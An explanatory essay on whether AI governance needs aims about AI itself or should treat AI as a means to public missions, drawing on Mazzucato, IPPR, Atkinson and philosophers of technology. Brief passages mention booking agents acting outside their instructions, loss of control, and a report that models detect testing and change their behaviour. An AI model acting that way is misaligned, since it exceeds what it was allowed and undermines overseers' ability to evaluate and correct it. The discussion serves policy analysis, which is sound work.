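# Whether AI should be governed by aims of its own or as a means to other public goals

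## The argument for giving AI governance its own aims

AI governance is the body of laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes a definition by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that also includes the aspiration that these arrangements promote good decisions, meaning effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. The definition does not specify what those decisions should achieve. A government can treat AI as a means to goals it already has, such as shorter hospital queues or lower carbon emissions, and it can also adopt goals about AI itself, such as keeping AI systems under human control. People disagree about whether it needs goals about AI itself.

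### A ministry that meets its target

A health ministry might buy AI to cut waiting times by reading scans, booking appointments and moving urgent patients up the list. Two years later, it could report a success because the average wait had fallen below the target. It might still have no figures on which hospital staff lost hours or pay as the software took over their tasks. It might also not have worked out what switching to another supplier would cost, or checked how often the booking system acted outside its instructions.

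The case is invented, and its least realistic part is that the target is met. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026), a think tank's assessment of public services, rates the NHS as unlikely to achieve any of the British government's goals for it. The rest of the case has close parallels. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (June 2026) announced £20 million to give every NHS trust in England, by 2029, AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays. It reported that more than 4 million people had received a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear, and that radiologists now took four days on average to analyse scans, against eight days previously for the most complex cases (not quite a like-for-like comparison). Counting patients and days makes sense for a department that wants more people to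 start treatment within 62 days of referral, but it gives no information about incomes, suppliers or how the software behaves.

In *The new politics of AI*, a paper for the British think tank IPPR, Jung (2025) expects back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs to be the most exposed in the first phase of AI adoption. Jung expects this to affect women more than men, because more women hold secretarial and administrative jobs.

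Dependence on a supplier is already a concern in the NHS, though over a data platform and not an AI product as such. The Federated Data Platform, run by a consortium led by the American company Palantir, links records that hospitals keep in different places and formats. Its expected benefits include faster treatment of patients on waiting lists, according to Powell (2026) in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*. In June 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the government to use a break clause and leave the contract in 2027, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). The MPs were worried about dependence rather than performance, according to The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir's £330M NHS data contract*. A system can work as intended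 and still leave the buyer unable to replace the seller. The government chose to stay until 2029. The health minister James Frith nonetheless told MPs that the NHS must avoid "over-dependence", according to Stan (2026) in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*.

Whether software stays within its instructions is a more pressing question with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, taking actions such as sending messages or changing bookings, with little human direction between steps. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has begun a programme to find out how it could safely use agents in its daily work, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026).

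### Objectives and regulatory targets

An objective, or aim, is an outcome by which people judge whether a policy has succeeded. The ministry's objective, for example, was shorter waits. An AI-specific objective, such as keeping AI systems under human control, refers to AI itself.

Governments pursue many of their larger objectives through missions. A mission is a public goal, usually with a measure and a date, around which a government organises investment, purchasing and rules. Jung's example is raising healthy life expectancy by ten years by 2035. Mission-oriented policy starts from a social problem and treats technologies as possible ways to solve it. AI is well suited to this role because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Jung compares it to electricity. A hospital, a tax office and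 a bank may all run software built on the same AI model.

A regulatory target, by contrast, is the thing a rule applies to. It may be a model (the trained program), a system (the product built around the model), a use, a company or a kind of conduct. The line between model and system is hard to draw in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers often make agents by layering tools and memory onto an existing model, and that when different companies add different layers, a vague boundary can put legal duties on the wrong firm.

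Discussions of AI policy often confuse a rule's objective with its target, as if a law that mentions AI must have an aim about AI. A rule's target is what it covers, while its objective can be found by asking what result would make its supporters call it a failure. Objectives and targets vary independently, as these examples show.

| | General objective | Objective about AI itself |
|---|---|---|
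| **Rule applies to AI** | Developers must show that a diagnostic model is accurate before hospitals use it. The aim is public health. | Developers must show that their staff can halt and correct a powerful model. The aim is human control of AI. |
| **Rule applies whatever the technology** | A hospital must pay for negligent treatment, whichever equipment its doctors used. The aim is patient safety. | Every company must pay for the damage its products do, and legislators raise the penalties so that AI developers keep their systems controllable. The aim is human control of AI. |

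California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, belongs in the top left cell. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which it identified as those trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill targeted AI specifically, but its aim was general, because mass casualties are a failure of public safety whatever causes them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also proposed regulating frontier models to protect public safety.

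People can also share an aim but disagree about what to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want to manage the risks of frontier AI, as the bill's sponsors did, but they think training computation is a poor way to identify dangerous models. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large developers, identified perhaps by their yearly spending on AI research.

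The bottom left cell holds most ordinary law. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. People tend to overlook the bottom right cell, where a legislature cares a great deal about AI in particular but decides that a rule applying to everybody is the best way to act on that concern.

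### The argument in four steps

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, describes the mitigation of AI's risks as the major objective of AI governance. Among those risks it lists the displacement of workers, wider social and economic disparities, and monopolies. But the existence of risks does not by itself show that governance needs new aims, since a government might already have the risks in hand under its goals for employment, competition or public safety. The argument has to close that gap. In full it runs:

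1. AI has hazards that can arise whichever goal people use it for.
2. The goals of other missions leave these hazards out, so a mission can succeed while the hazards grow.
3. Policymakers neglect hazards that lie outside all of their goals.
4. Therefore, governance needs aims about AI itself.

The opening premise concerns harms that occur without misuse. In the waiting-times case, everyone's purpose is good, yet the clerks lose income and the booking system exceeds its instructions. This differs from a crime such as fraud committed with AI, where the harm comes from the criminal's purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends the same separation, with one framework for misuse and another for risks that originate in the AI system. The argument relies mainly on two hazards, widened inequality and loss of control, a situation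 in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

Premise 2 concerns what a ministry measures. Its officials may care very much about the clerks, but they report on waiting times, and job losses in the booking office do not change the average wait. The widespread use of AI makes this worse. Each of twenty ministries may see a small loss of jobs and a handful of odd actions by software, none large enough to affect its own target, while nobody adds up the total.

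Premise 3 is a claim about how governments behave. It would be false of a government whose courts, auditors and legislators reliably dealt with whatever its ministries left out.

The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. It also assumes that adopting an aim reduces neglect, which is plausible, though governments have adopted many aims and then ignored them. And it assumes that no simpler remedy, such as adding two or three more measures to the ministry's existing target, would work as well.

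### How much the conclusion demands

"Governance needs aims about AI itself" can mean at least three things, and they would lead the ministry to buy different systems. Suppose it is offered three. System A would shorten the average wait by 12 weeks but acts outside its instructions in 20 of every 1,000 cases. System B would shorten the wait by 10 weeks and acts outside its instructions in 5 of every 1,000 cases. System C would shorten the wait by only 4 weeks and acts outside its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 cases.

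In the weakest version of the argument, AI's hazards act as limits on other missions. The ministry still aims for short waits, but it may not buy any system that exceeds its instructions in more than, say, 10 cases per 1,000, which rules out A. It then buys B, the faster of the remaining two, and has no reason to care that C exceeds its instructions less often, because both are within the limit.

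A stronger version gives control of AI equal standing with health. Each aim then has its own measure, and probably its own budget and minister, and the government trades one against the other. The best choice depends on the rate of exchange. If the government would accept an extra week of waiting to avoid two of these cases per 1,000, it should buy B. If it would accept the extra week only to avoid ten, it should buy A, which the limit ruled out. Equal standing is therefore not always the more cautious policy, but it gives some value to every improvement in control, however good control already is.

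The strongest version gives the aim about AI precedence. The government first picks the options that do best on control and considers waiting times only to choose among those. It therefore buys C and accepts six weeks of extra waiting compared with B. Few people would defend this for a booking system that occasionally sends a letter to the wrong patient, but it is easier to defend when the possible harm is permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) divides loss of control into three grades: deviations that people can contain easily, severe damage that they can contain with difficulty, and events that are both maximally severe and permanent. A government could reasonably trade off the mildest grade against other goods and give precedence only to preventing the worst.

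### Who disputes what

People who regard AI as a neutral instrument, whose good and bad effects depend only on its users' purposes, reject premise 1, as do many who regard it as a normal technology with familiar risks. They can point out that dependence on a supplier, one of the ministry's blind spots, comes with ordinary software too, as the Palantir contract shows. The evidence for loss of control is also in question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds most components of the loss-of-control theory only weakly plausible, but adds that weak findings in current systems do not refute it, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only at capability levels nobody has tested yet.

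Supporters of missions can answer premise 2 by writing better missions. A government with a serious employment goal would count the clerks' lost wages. Jung asks for specific sub-targets and much more detailed monitoring of where organisations deploy AI. His position is awkward for both sides. He holds that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and that AI systems which make decisions are "not just tools – they are actors", which is close to premise 1, but he concludes from this that governments should steer AI towards public missions, alongside the safety work they already do.

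Both sides can cite the Palantir affair when arguing about premise 3. By Powell's account, the priorities the government expected the platform to support did not include avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Two parliamentary committees took up the issue anyway, which suggests that a democracy can notice what its ministries do not measure. But the committees' calls came years after NHS England had awarded the contract, and the government extended it. NHS England and Palantir maintain that the contract had safeguards against lock-in from the start.

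Some legal writers appear to oppose this conclusion because they reject AI exceptionalism, the view that AI differs enough from other technologies to need its own laws, institutions or aims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against statutes that target specific technological threats, on the grounds that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation invites biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. This is an objection to making AI a target of regulation. It counts against aims about AI only if governments cannot pursue those aims through general law, and they might be able to do so through the liability rule in the table.

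## AI as a means to public missions

The idea that governments should point AI at public goals owes much to Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. Economists usually justify public spending on technology on the grounds that companies invest too little in research, because rivals can copy the results, so the state must make up the shortfall. Mazzucato (2025), in *Directing Growth*, argues that governments should go further and shape markets by choosing a direction, then using loans, purchasing and rules to make it worthwhile for companies to follow.

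### Starting from a problem

The model for this approach is the Apollo programme. As Mazzucato (2025) recounts in *What we can learn from our journeys to the moon*, NASA had to land people on the moon and bring them back within a short time, which required new food, clothing, materials, electronics and software. NASA also moved from "cost-plus" contracts to contracts based on the challenge to be solved. Cost-plus contracts cover a company's costs and add a profit, which gives the company little reason to economise or invent.

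A current European Union mission aims to cut plastic litter at sea by at least half by 2030. Companies might do this with new packaging, better waste collection or machines that gather litter from the water. Mazzucato thinks it is critical for the government to leave this choice open, so that people can try many solutions and improve the ones that work.

If technology is a means to public missions, it cannot itself be a mission. A government that announces an "AI mission" has chosen a solution before identifying the problem. If the mission were to clean the sea, the government would fund AI only where it does the job better than the alternatives.

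Mazzucato argues that growth cannot be a mission either, and she disagrees with the British government, which made growth one of its missions. Growth has a direction as well as a rate, and an economy can hit a growth target by polluting more, so the target gives companies no guidance on what to build. Mazzucato expects growth to result from missions, because a serious mission requires investment in many industries at once.

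Public support should also come with conditions. The German public bank KfW lends to steelmakers that commit to cutting emissions. The British government helped fund the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on terms that kept prices affordable and limited profits during the pandemic. Mazzucato also favours profit-sharing. *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026) helps to explain why with the example of two loans that the US Department of Energy guaranteed in 2009, $465 million to Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, a solar panel maker. Tesla thrived, but Solyndra went bankrupt within two years. If the state bears the losses when companies like Solyndra fail, it needs a share of the gains when companies like Tesla succeed so that it can keep investing.

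Conditions can also protect things outside the mission. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered about $53 billion for making semiconductors, and its conditions included minimum standards for job quality, which a factory does not need to make chips. The health ministry with the AI booking system could similarly require the supplier to use open data formats and to report every action the software takes outside its instructions, without adopting an aim about AI. But somebody has to think of such conditions and enforce them. Mazzucato warns that the CHIPS Act will fall short of its potential without proper ways of holding companies to its terms.

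### Applying the approach to AI

Mazzucato, Schaake and colleagues (2022) brought this thinking to AI in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*. As countries competed to lead in AI innovation, the paper called for more deliberate choices about its direction, backed by a global policy agenda. The paper opened by warning that the unregulated expansion of AI could worsen economic inequality and violate human rights. It also pointed out that American public investment since the 1950s had laid the groundwork for today's AI tools, which supports the public's claim to some say over their use.

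Later statements applied the same reasoning to new policies. After the European Union settled the text of its AI Act in December 2023, Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) called regulation necessary but insufficient, and wanted governments to also design systems and shape markets. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030, alongside £14 billion in commitments from technology firms. Arab News' *Governing AI for the public interest* urged the government to move beyond its "unbalanced relationships" with the industry. A mission theorist would also note that computing power is an input, so a government can meet this target without solving any particular problem.

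In *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, which Gulf News published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Mazzucato focuses on market power. Even if AI cost nothing to build, she argues, anyone deploying it would need the cloud computing platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies can collect rents, which are income from controlling access to something rather than producing it. She proposes building a decentralised innovation system early, instead of regulating or taxing the industry afterwards.

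Her latest book, *The Common Good Economy* (2026), adds that how a society reaches its goals matters as much as what the goals are. In an interview with the German magazine Surplus in September 2026, Mazzucato explained that the "how" includes relations between capital and labour and between the public and private sectors. Her advice to leave the "how" open applies to technical solutions, which engineers remain free to choose, while the terms on which governments, companies and workers deal with each other are part of what the policy should get right. A hospital that shortened its queues by dismissing its clerks without consulting them would have done badly by this standard, whether it replaced them with AI or with a filing system, so the standard is still not an aim about AI.

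### Whether growth and social goals are compatible

Governments were writing about the purpose of AI well before these papers. In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) read 49 policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the European Union and the United States. She looked for two "frames", or accounts of what needs fixing and how. In the economic frame, the purpose of technology is to raise growth and keep a country competitive, while in the societal frame it is to help with problems such as disease and climate change.

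Ulnicane found both economic and social goals for AI in policy documents, often in the same one. A White House report suggested that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035 in the countries it covered. The European Commission worried that European industry might "miss the train", and also credited AI with helping to treat chronic diseases and fight climate change. Ulnicane objects that the documents present AI as a simple technical fix for problems that also need political and institutional change.

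Britain's industrial strategy listed AI itself as one of four "Grand Challenges", alongside clean growth, the ageing society and the future of mobility. AI is a technology, while the other three are changes that a society has to manage or bring about. Mazzucato was working in 2018 to reorganise the same strategy around problems, so policymakers can evidently confuse a technology with a problem even where the theory is being applied.

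Ulnicane had expected a controversy between the two frames and found none. The documents mention growth and social goals side by side without discussing when one helps the other, or what a government should give up if they conflict. She did not count how many documents used each frame, and all 49 predate the current generation of AI. She also set aside what they said about risks to concentrate on questions of purpose, so her findings don't show whether governments had also adopted aims about AI's hazards.

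Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, believes that solving social problems and speeding up growth are conflicting goals. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, he notes that money for innovation is limited and asks which would do more for Europe's growth and competitiveness, a targeted strategy for AI and robotics or one for cleaner oceans. He accepts that a democracy may decide to put the oceans first, but he objects to the promise that missions will achieve both goals at once, because it hides the trade-off.

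Atkinson would ask anyone proposing a mission whether the problem is worth the money given its other possible uses, whether regulation or ordinary public building would work better than innovation policy, and whether the promised economic benefits will arrive. He prefers "mission-enabled innovation", where a government picks missions that also build competitive industries. His example is housing construction, where 3D printing and robotic assembly could lower costs and create firms that sell abroad.

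Mazzucato's main answer is that public investment has a multiplier effect, meaning the economy grows by more than the government spends. *Directing Growth* cites an estimate by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility that raising public investment by 1% of GDP a year would lift output by 2.5% over 50 years. It also cites work by Mazzucato and two co-authors, which found that public investment in research and development raises GDP and private research more than public investment in general does.

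This is decent evidence for funding research, but it does not answer Atkinson. It compares research with other kinds of public investment, while he compares one research programme with another. Mazzucato herself says the multiplier is not guaranteed.

A better reply for her defenders would be that, because AI is a general-purpose technology, a mission to clean the oceans would probably involve buying a good deal of it, for instance to find litter in satellite images or to guide the machines that collect the litter. The choice between AI and the oceans is then less stark than Atkinson suggests, although a dedicated AI programme would presumably still do more for AI firms. Defenders could also admit that cleaner oceans may mean somewhat less growth and argue that they are worth it, which is an answer Atkinson's first question invites.

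Atkinson and Mazzucato both treat AI as a means to other goals, but they disagree about which ones. Atkinson wants to use it for growth and staying ahead of China, and Mazzucato wants to use it to solve social problems. Settling their dispute would not show whether AI also needs to be governed by aims of its own.

### Acceleration, safety and direction

At IPPR, Jung sorts AI policy into three orientations: "accelerationism", "safety-ism" and "directionism".

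| Orientation | Aim | Typical tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceleration** | More AI, better and cheaper, across the economy | Capital, computing power, skilled staff | Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| **Safety** | Avoiding clearly identified risks | Safety tests, privacy safeguards, checks for bias | The EU's AI Act, national AI safety institutes |
| **Direction** | AI that helps to solve chosen social problems | Targeted funding, public purchasing, conditions on the use of public infrastructure | Missions for preventive health or the climate |

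In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) call growing Europe's AI sector "a means to an end" and complain that governments still measure their success mainly by investment and the sector's growth.

If this account of the measures is right, European governments already have an objective for AI itself. A minister could meet a target for the size of the AI sector without improving anyone's health or reducing pollution. Governments therefore face a choice about which aims to have for AI, as well as whether to have any, since a government can aim for AI to succeed without having any aim about its hazards.

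Jung reserves missions for areas with a clear goal and slow progress, such as health, housing costs and the energy transition. He would leave customer-service chatbots and most financial software to existing rules and regulators. In other areas, AI may change society a great deal, but nobody yet knows what to aim for. His main example is AI companions, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. Two of them, Replika and Character.AI, had 30 million and 20 million users in 2024. In these areas, he recommends that governments slow adoption, experiment on a limited scale and adjust. The reason for going slowly is AI's possible effect on people's relationships, not a mission, so on this point Jung comes close to those who want AI governed by aims of its own.

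### Where the figure of 85% comes from

Powell and Jung argue that companies will not steer AI towards public problems on their own. Their main evidence is that 85% of AI applications target general process improvements, while only 15% target specific problems in specific sectors.

The figures come from *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025), which uses a database of about 3,200 AI organisations with offices in Britain. The researchers started from a list kept by UKRI, the country's main public funder of research, and added 63 more organisations, such as Palantir and IBM. They used a language model to search the web for information about each organisation and summarise it, then used GPT-4 to classify whether its product solves a narrow or a general problem and whether it sells to one sector or many. The 15% covers products that are narrow in both respects,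 such as one that detects damp in homes. Everything else falls in the 85%, including a product that improves "business processes" for any buyer and a general tool that a company sells only to hospitals.

Each firm counts once, so a start-up with three customers weighs as much as IBM. The count also leaves out ordinary businesses that use general AI tools. The 85% therefore describes what British AI firms offer for sale, though the later phrase "AI applications" makes it sound like a finding about how people use AI. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked 50 firms by hand and found the sources and summaries accurate, but they report no similar check on GPT-4's sorting. They call their findings "indicative and experimental, rather than conclusive".

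General-purpose products may also do a lot for public goals. The same paper describes how factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, but became far more productive once they had redesigned their layouts. A scheduling tool that any employer can use might shorten hospital queues more than a specialised one that few hospitals buy.

In a table of 200 health products and services, 48 improve diagnosis, 32 help to discover or develop drugs and 24 improve treatment. Another 24, or 12%, aim to prevent illness, and none connects local services, schools and employers to improve health across a community. The market seems to neglect prevention, but it's unclear by how much because nobody knows what the right share would be.

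### From a health mission to a purchase

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also use prevention to show how a mission could guide AI in practice. Their mission is to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between the richest and poorest regions of England by 2035. No company can act on a goal that broad, so the government has to break it down. One branch of the mission is prevention, which includes childhood health and the "food environment", meaning which foods are cheap, visible and heavily advertised. A company could work on improving the food environment for young people so that fewer of them become obese. Jung gives a 25% cut in childhood obesity by 2035 as an example of a matching target.

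The government then looks at what existing products don't do. The app EatingAI, for example, recommends meals and tracks calories, which helps people who have already decided to eat better. It does not change what shops promote or what healthy food costs, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan think new tools should address those causes.

Two kinds of policy could bring such tools about. "Technology push" lowers the cost of inventing them, for instance through grants from Innovate UK, a public agency, to firms working on the chosen problem. "Demand pull" gives the inventors a customer. Powell and Jung favour outcomes-based procurement, in which a public body pays for a result, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of buying software licences. A health authority might offer to pay for a measured fall in obesity among local ten-year-olds and let bidders propose how to achieve it, with or without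 AI. One bidder might use AI to help the council plan where food shops open.

Powell and Jung do not expect AI to do this alone. They warn that adding AI to health services without building up community health would widen the gap the mission is supposed to close, because those services already fail to reach many disadvantaged people. They also concede that governments have little capacity for this kind of purchasing.

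A target for obesity leaves out the same things as one for waiting times, and paying for outcomes could make this worse, because the buyer deliberately leaves the method to the company. The authority can write conditions into the contract, as the American government did for semiconductors, but it has to think of them separately because they don't follow from an obesity target.

### Embedding AI as the task

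The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) uses "mission" in a different sense in its report *Mission AI* (2021), where it refers to the government's task of embedding AI in society. The Dutch title, *Opgave AI*, is closer to "the task of AI". The report describes AI as a "system technology", comparable to electricity or the combustion engine. It divides the government's task into five parts: correcting myths about AI, making it work in practical settings, involving citizens and other groups, regulating it, and settling the country's international position.

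Mazzucato would not consider this objective a mission, because it has no measure of success or deadline and it starts from the technology. It is a broad objective about AI itself that covers both adoption and protection from harm.

Jung's account of how cars changed cities shows what the Dutch council's approach might detect. From the 1920s, many Western cities rebuilt themselves around the car. Los Angeles built highways through established neighbourhoods, and shops and offices moved to the suburbs. A mission to shorten journeys could have been counted a success for years while this happened. Jung uses the history to argue for steering AI early, but it supports the council's approach at least as well, because the damage came from one technology spreading through all of city life. The weakness of the council's aim is that failure is hard to define. Anyone can check whether an obesity rate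 has fallen by a quarter, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a country has embedded AI well.

### Whether anyone holds the pure instrument view

Advocates of missions mostly reject the idea that AI is a neutral instrument, which is the view that the argument for AI-specific aims can most easily rebut. In the Gulf News article, Mazzucato criticizes commentators for discussing AI "as if it was a neutral technology", and predicts "new and deeper inequalities" if governments leave the industry's structure alone. Ulnicane holds that no technology is just a neutral tool, since each carries the values and power relations of the society that makes it, and Jung, as already noted, calls AI systems actors.

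Powell and Jung report that models can now detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that leading companies have dropped firm commitments to hold back powerful models until safety measures are proven. They infer that nobody can be certain of making the latest models safe. They also worry about job losses. IPPR's earlier scenarios for Britain ranged from no jobs lost to 8 million.

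These writers deny neutrality for different reasons, only some of which support the argument for new aims. Mazzucato's complaint in the article is mainly about who controls the infrastructure. A government could fully accept it and respond with competition policy and public computing without ever considering whether AI might act outside human control. Jung's claim about actors bears directly on that question.

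The more optimistic passages of the documents that Ulnicane studied come closest to treating AI purely as an instrument, presenting it as a ready-made solution to social problems. Even there, she notes, policymakers raised concerns about safety, privacy and accountability. Hardly anyone seems to defend the pure instrument view outright. It is easier to find in how departments measure success. A department that tracks only obesity rates treats AI as neutral in practice, whatever its officials believe.

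Mission advocates who accept that AI has hazards of its own need a way to deal with them, and Jung and his colleagues propose a separate strand of policy. IPPR's *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* (2023) had already put missions, risk supervision and competition policy under separate headings, and Powell and Jung call work on safety "essential". They add that it is not enough, because people will accept the remaining risks only if they can see what AI is for. This leaves room for an aim about AI itself, at least as a limit on what missions may do. But Powell and Jung do not rank safety against missions, so they do not tell a minister which should give way when a health mission depends on a system that nobody can reliably correct.

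## Whether AI is a neutral instrument

Writers who deny that AI is a neutral instrument can mean different things, because the word "neutral" tends to combine three claims. A tool is morally neutral if it carries no values, so that praise and blame belong only to the people who make and use it. It is distributionally neutral if it favours no group, whoever uses it. It is behaviourally neutral if it does what its user directs. A tool can be neutral in one sense but not another. A staircase behaves predictably but shuts out people in wheelchairs, while a car with bad brakes may not stop when its driver wants it to, but endangers rich and poor drivers alike.

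The argument for governing AI by aims of its own starts from hazards that can arise whichever goal people use AI for. It therefore depends on AI failing at least one of these tests, and it matters a good deal which one AI fails.

### Pitt's defence of moral neutrality

According to Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology*, the most widely accepted view is that technologies are simply tools for their users' purposes, and this view is also dominant among modern governments. Philosophers seldom defend it explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who wrote the 2014 article "'Guns Don't Kill, People Kill'".

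Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind and that every design decision involves values. But he thinks of values as what motivates people to act, and he denies that a builder's values pass into the thing built, because nothing observable in an object would identify them. An engineer can measure a bridge's height and the load it bears, but no measurement would reveal that the designer despised the people who could not pass under it. An inspector could not tell that bridge from an identical one that another designer had built to save money.

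Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, replies to this kind of argument by comparing technologies to money. No scientific study of a 1,000-yen note will find what makes it money, yet it is money. Technologies might carry values in a similar way, as social objects. Pitt could answer that a banknote is money only because people treat it as money, and that the value therefore lies in the people.

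By this stage the disagreement is about where to locate a value, and not much in policy depends on it. Both sides can agree about why the designer chose the height and which vehicles fit underneath. The neutrality thesis does have one apparent practical consequence. According to an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, it seems to absolve inventors and engineers of responsibility for the harm their creations do. But Pitt's version need not absolve them, because if the values are in the builders, we can still hold the builders responsible for those values.

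### Winner's two theses

The best-known case against neutrality is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner (2020) recalls in *The whale and the reactor* that many social scientists dismissed the question as absurd because they thought politics happened in parties, elections and class struggles. He had two theses, which need different evidence.

People can settle a political matter, such as who may go where, by designing an artifact instead of passing a law. A low bridge can keep buses off a road as effectively as a ban.

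The other is that some technologies require or favour certain social arrangements, whatever their designers wanted. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) explains that Winner classified these technologies by whether they strictly require an arrangement or are only highly compatible with it, and by whether the arrangement lies within the technology's operation or in the society around it. Nuclear power is the example of a strict internal requirement, because a reactor needs disciplined staff and guards for its fuel even in a country where people dislike hierarchy.

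Joerges also attributes a much stronger claim to Winner, that people cannot choose nuclear plants and keep democratic social forms. That looks wrong, at least as worded, since France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and still holds free elections. It is far easier to defend a claim about how a technology must be run internally than one about the society around it, and similar caution seems sensible with claims that AI by its nature centralises power.

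### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's main example of deliberate design was a set of about 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of New York's road and park system from the 1920s onwards, had them built. Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered bridges too low for buses, to limit poorer families' access to the state parks, including Jones Beach. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled measuring one bridge and finding it only 11 feet above the kerb.

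Joerges thinks the story is false. He could find no source for it beyond these two conversations, which took place decades after construction. American parkways banned buses and lorries (the only exception he knows of is the road from Washington to Mount Vernon), so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had built the bridges higher. People could also reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, and engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive.

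The planning historian Thomas Campanella wrote in an article excerpted in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* that he had his own doubts, so he measured the bridges. According to the results quoted in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017), the 20 original bridges on the relevant part of Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of 2.73 metres eastbound, while the averages on three comparable parkways of the same period were 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres. Campanella concluded that Shapiro was apparently right.

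The low bridges are evidence of prejudice, because a general ban on buses does not explain why Moses built lower than other parkway builders who worked under the same ban. They do not prove it, since he may have built low to save money or because he liked the look, and Joerges notes that Moses took care to fit each bridge into its landscape. Campanella also found that Caro was wrong about another of Moses's beaches, Jacob Riis Park, where the original plan included places for buses to drop off passengers. The argument became political in 2021, when the American transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, repeated the story. A *Washington Post* fact-checker then found reputable researchers on both sides, as Brasuell (2021) reported in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*.

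Winner still defends the example but no longer relies on it much. He writes that readers can look for political artifacts elsewhere, whatever they think of the bridges. He adds to the confusion by placing the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways, and by naming Koppelman, not Shapiro, as the source for Moses's motive. Joerges had already compared the story's many retellings to a game of Chinese whispers.

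Whether the bridges were neutral does not depend on what Moses intended. Pitt could accept every word of Caro's account and still say that the prejudice belonged to Moses and was not a property of the bridges. But the bridges were not distributionally neutral, because cars fit under them, buses did not, and poorer people were less likely to own cars. Joerges cites another example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A door with an automatic closer is hard to use for small children, very old people and anyone carrying parcels, though its designer presumably did not mean to disadvantage them.

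The bridges' effect also depended on what was around them. According to Caro, Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. With a train to the beach, the low bridges would have mattered much less, so a government can sometimes reduce a technology's unequal effects by changing its surroundings rather than the technology itself. But physical things are harder to undo than rules. A legislature could lift a ban on buses in an afternoon, but the low bridges are still there, and NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* mentions that lorries and buses still occasionally hit them.

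### Feenberg's two theories and a third

Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, places these disputes within a larger contrast between instrumental and substantive theories. On an instrumental theory, technology serves values that people form elsewhere, in politics or culture. He identifies four senses in which technology is neutral on this theory: tools are indifferent to the ends they serve, they work equally well under any political system, they rest on scientific truths that hold everywhere, and people can judge them everywhere by the single standard of efficiency.

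If all that is right, values can limit technology but cannot reshape it, and each limit makes it somewhat less efficient. The health ministry faced this trade-off when it chose among three booking systems, because every improvement in control meant patients waited some weeks longer. Feenberg would ask why the suppliers had designed only those three.

According to substantive theories, which Feenberg associates with Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, technology remakes a society whatever people use it for. For example, an instrumentalist may see only a convenient meal in fast food and overlook what a family loses when it stops eating together. In Feenberg's comparison, instrumentalists think technology is like money, which can serve any way of life, while substantive theorists think it is more like a religion, which commits people to a particular one.

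Feenberg complains that both theories let people only accept or reject technology. He thinks that designs embody values, but that people can choose among designs and so among values. In response to the slogan about guns, he argues that arming a population produces a different society. A legislature deciding whether to have an armed or unarmed population makes what he calls a "meta-choice", a choice about the framework in which everyone then acts. He wants citizens to have more say in such choices.

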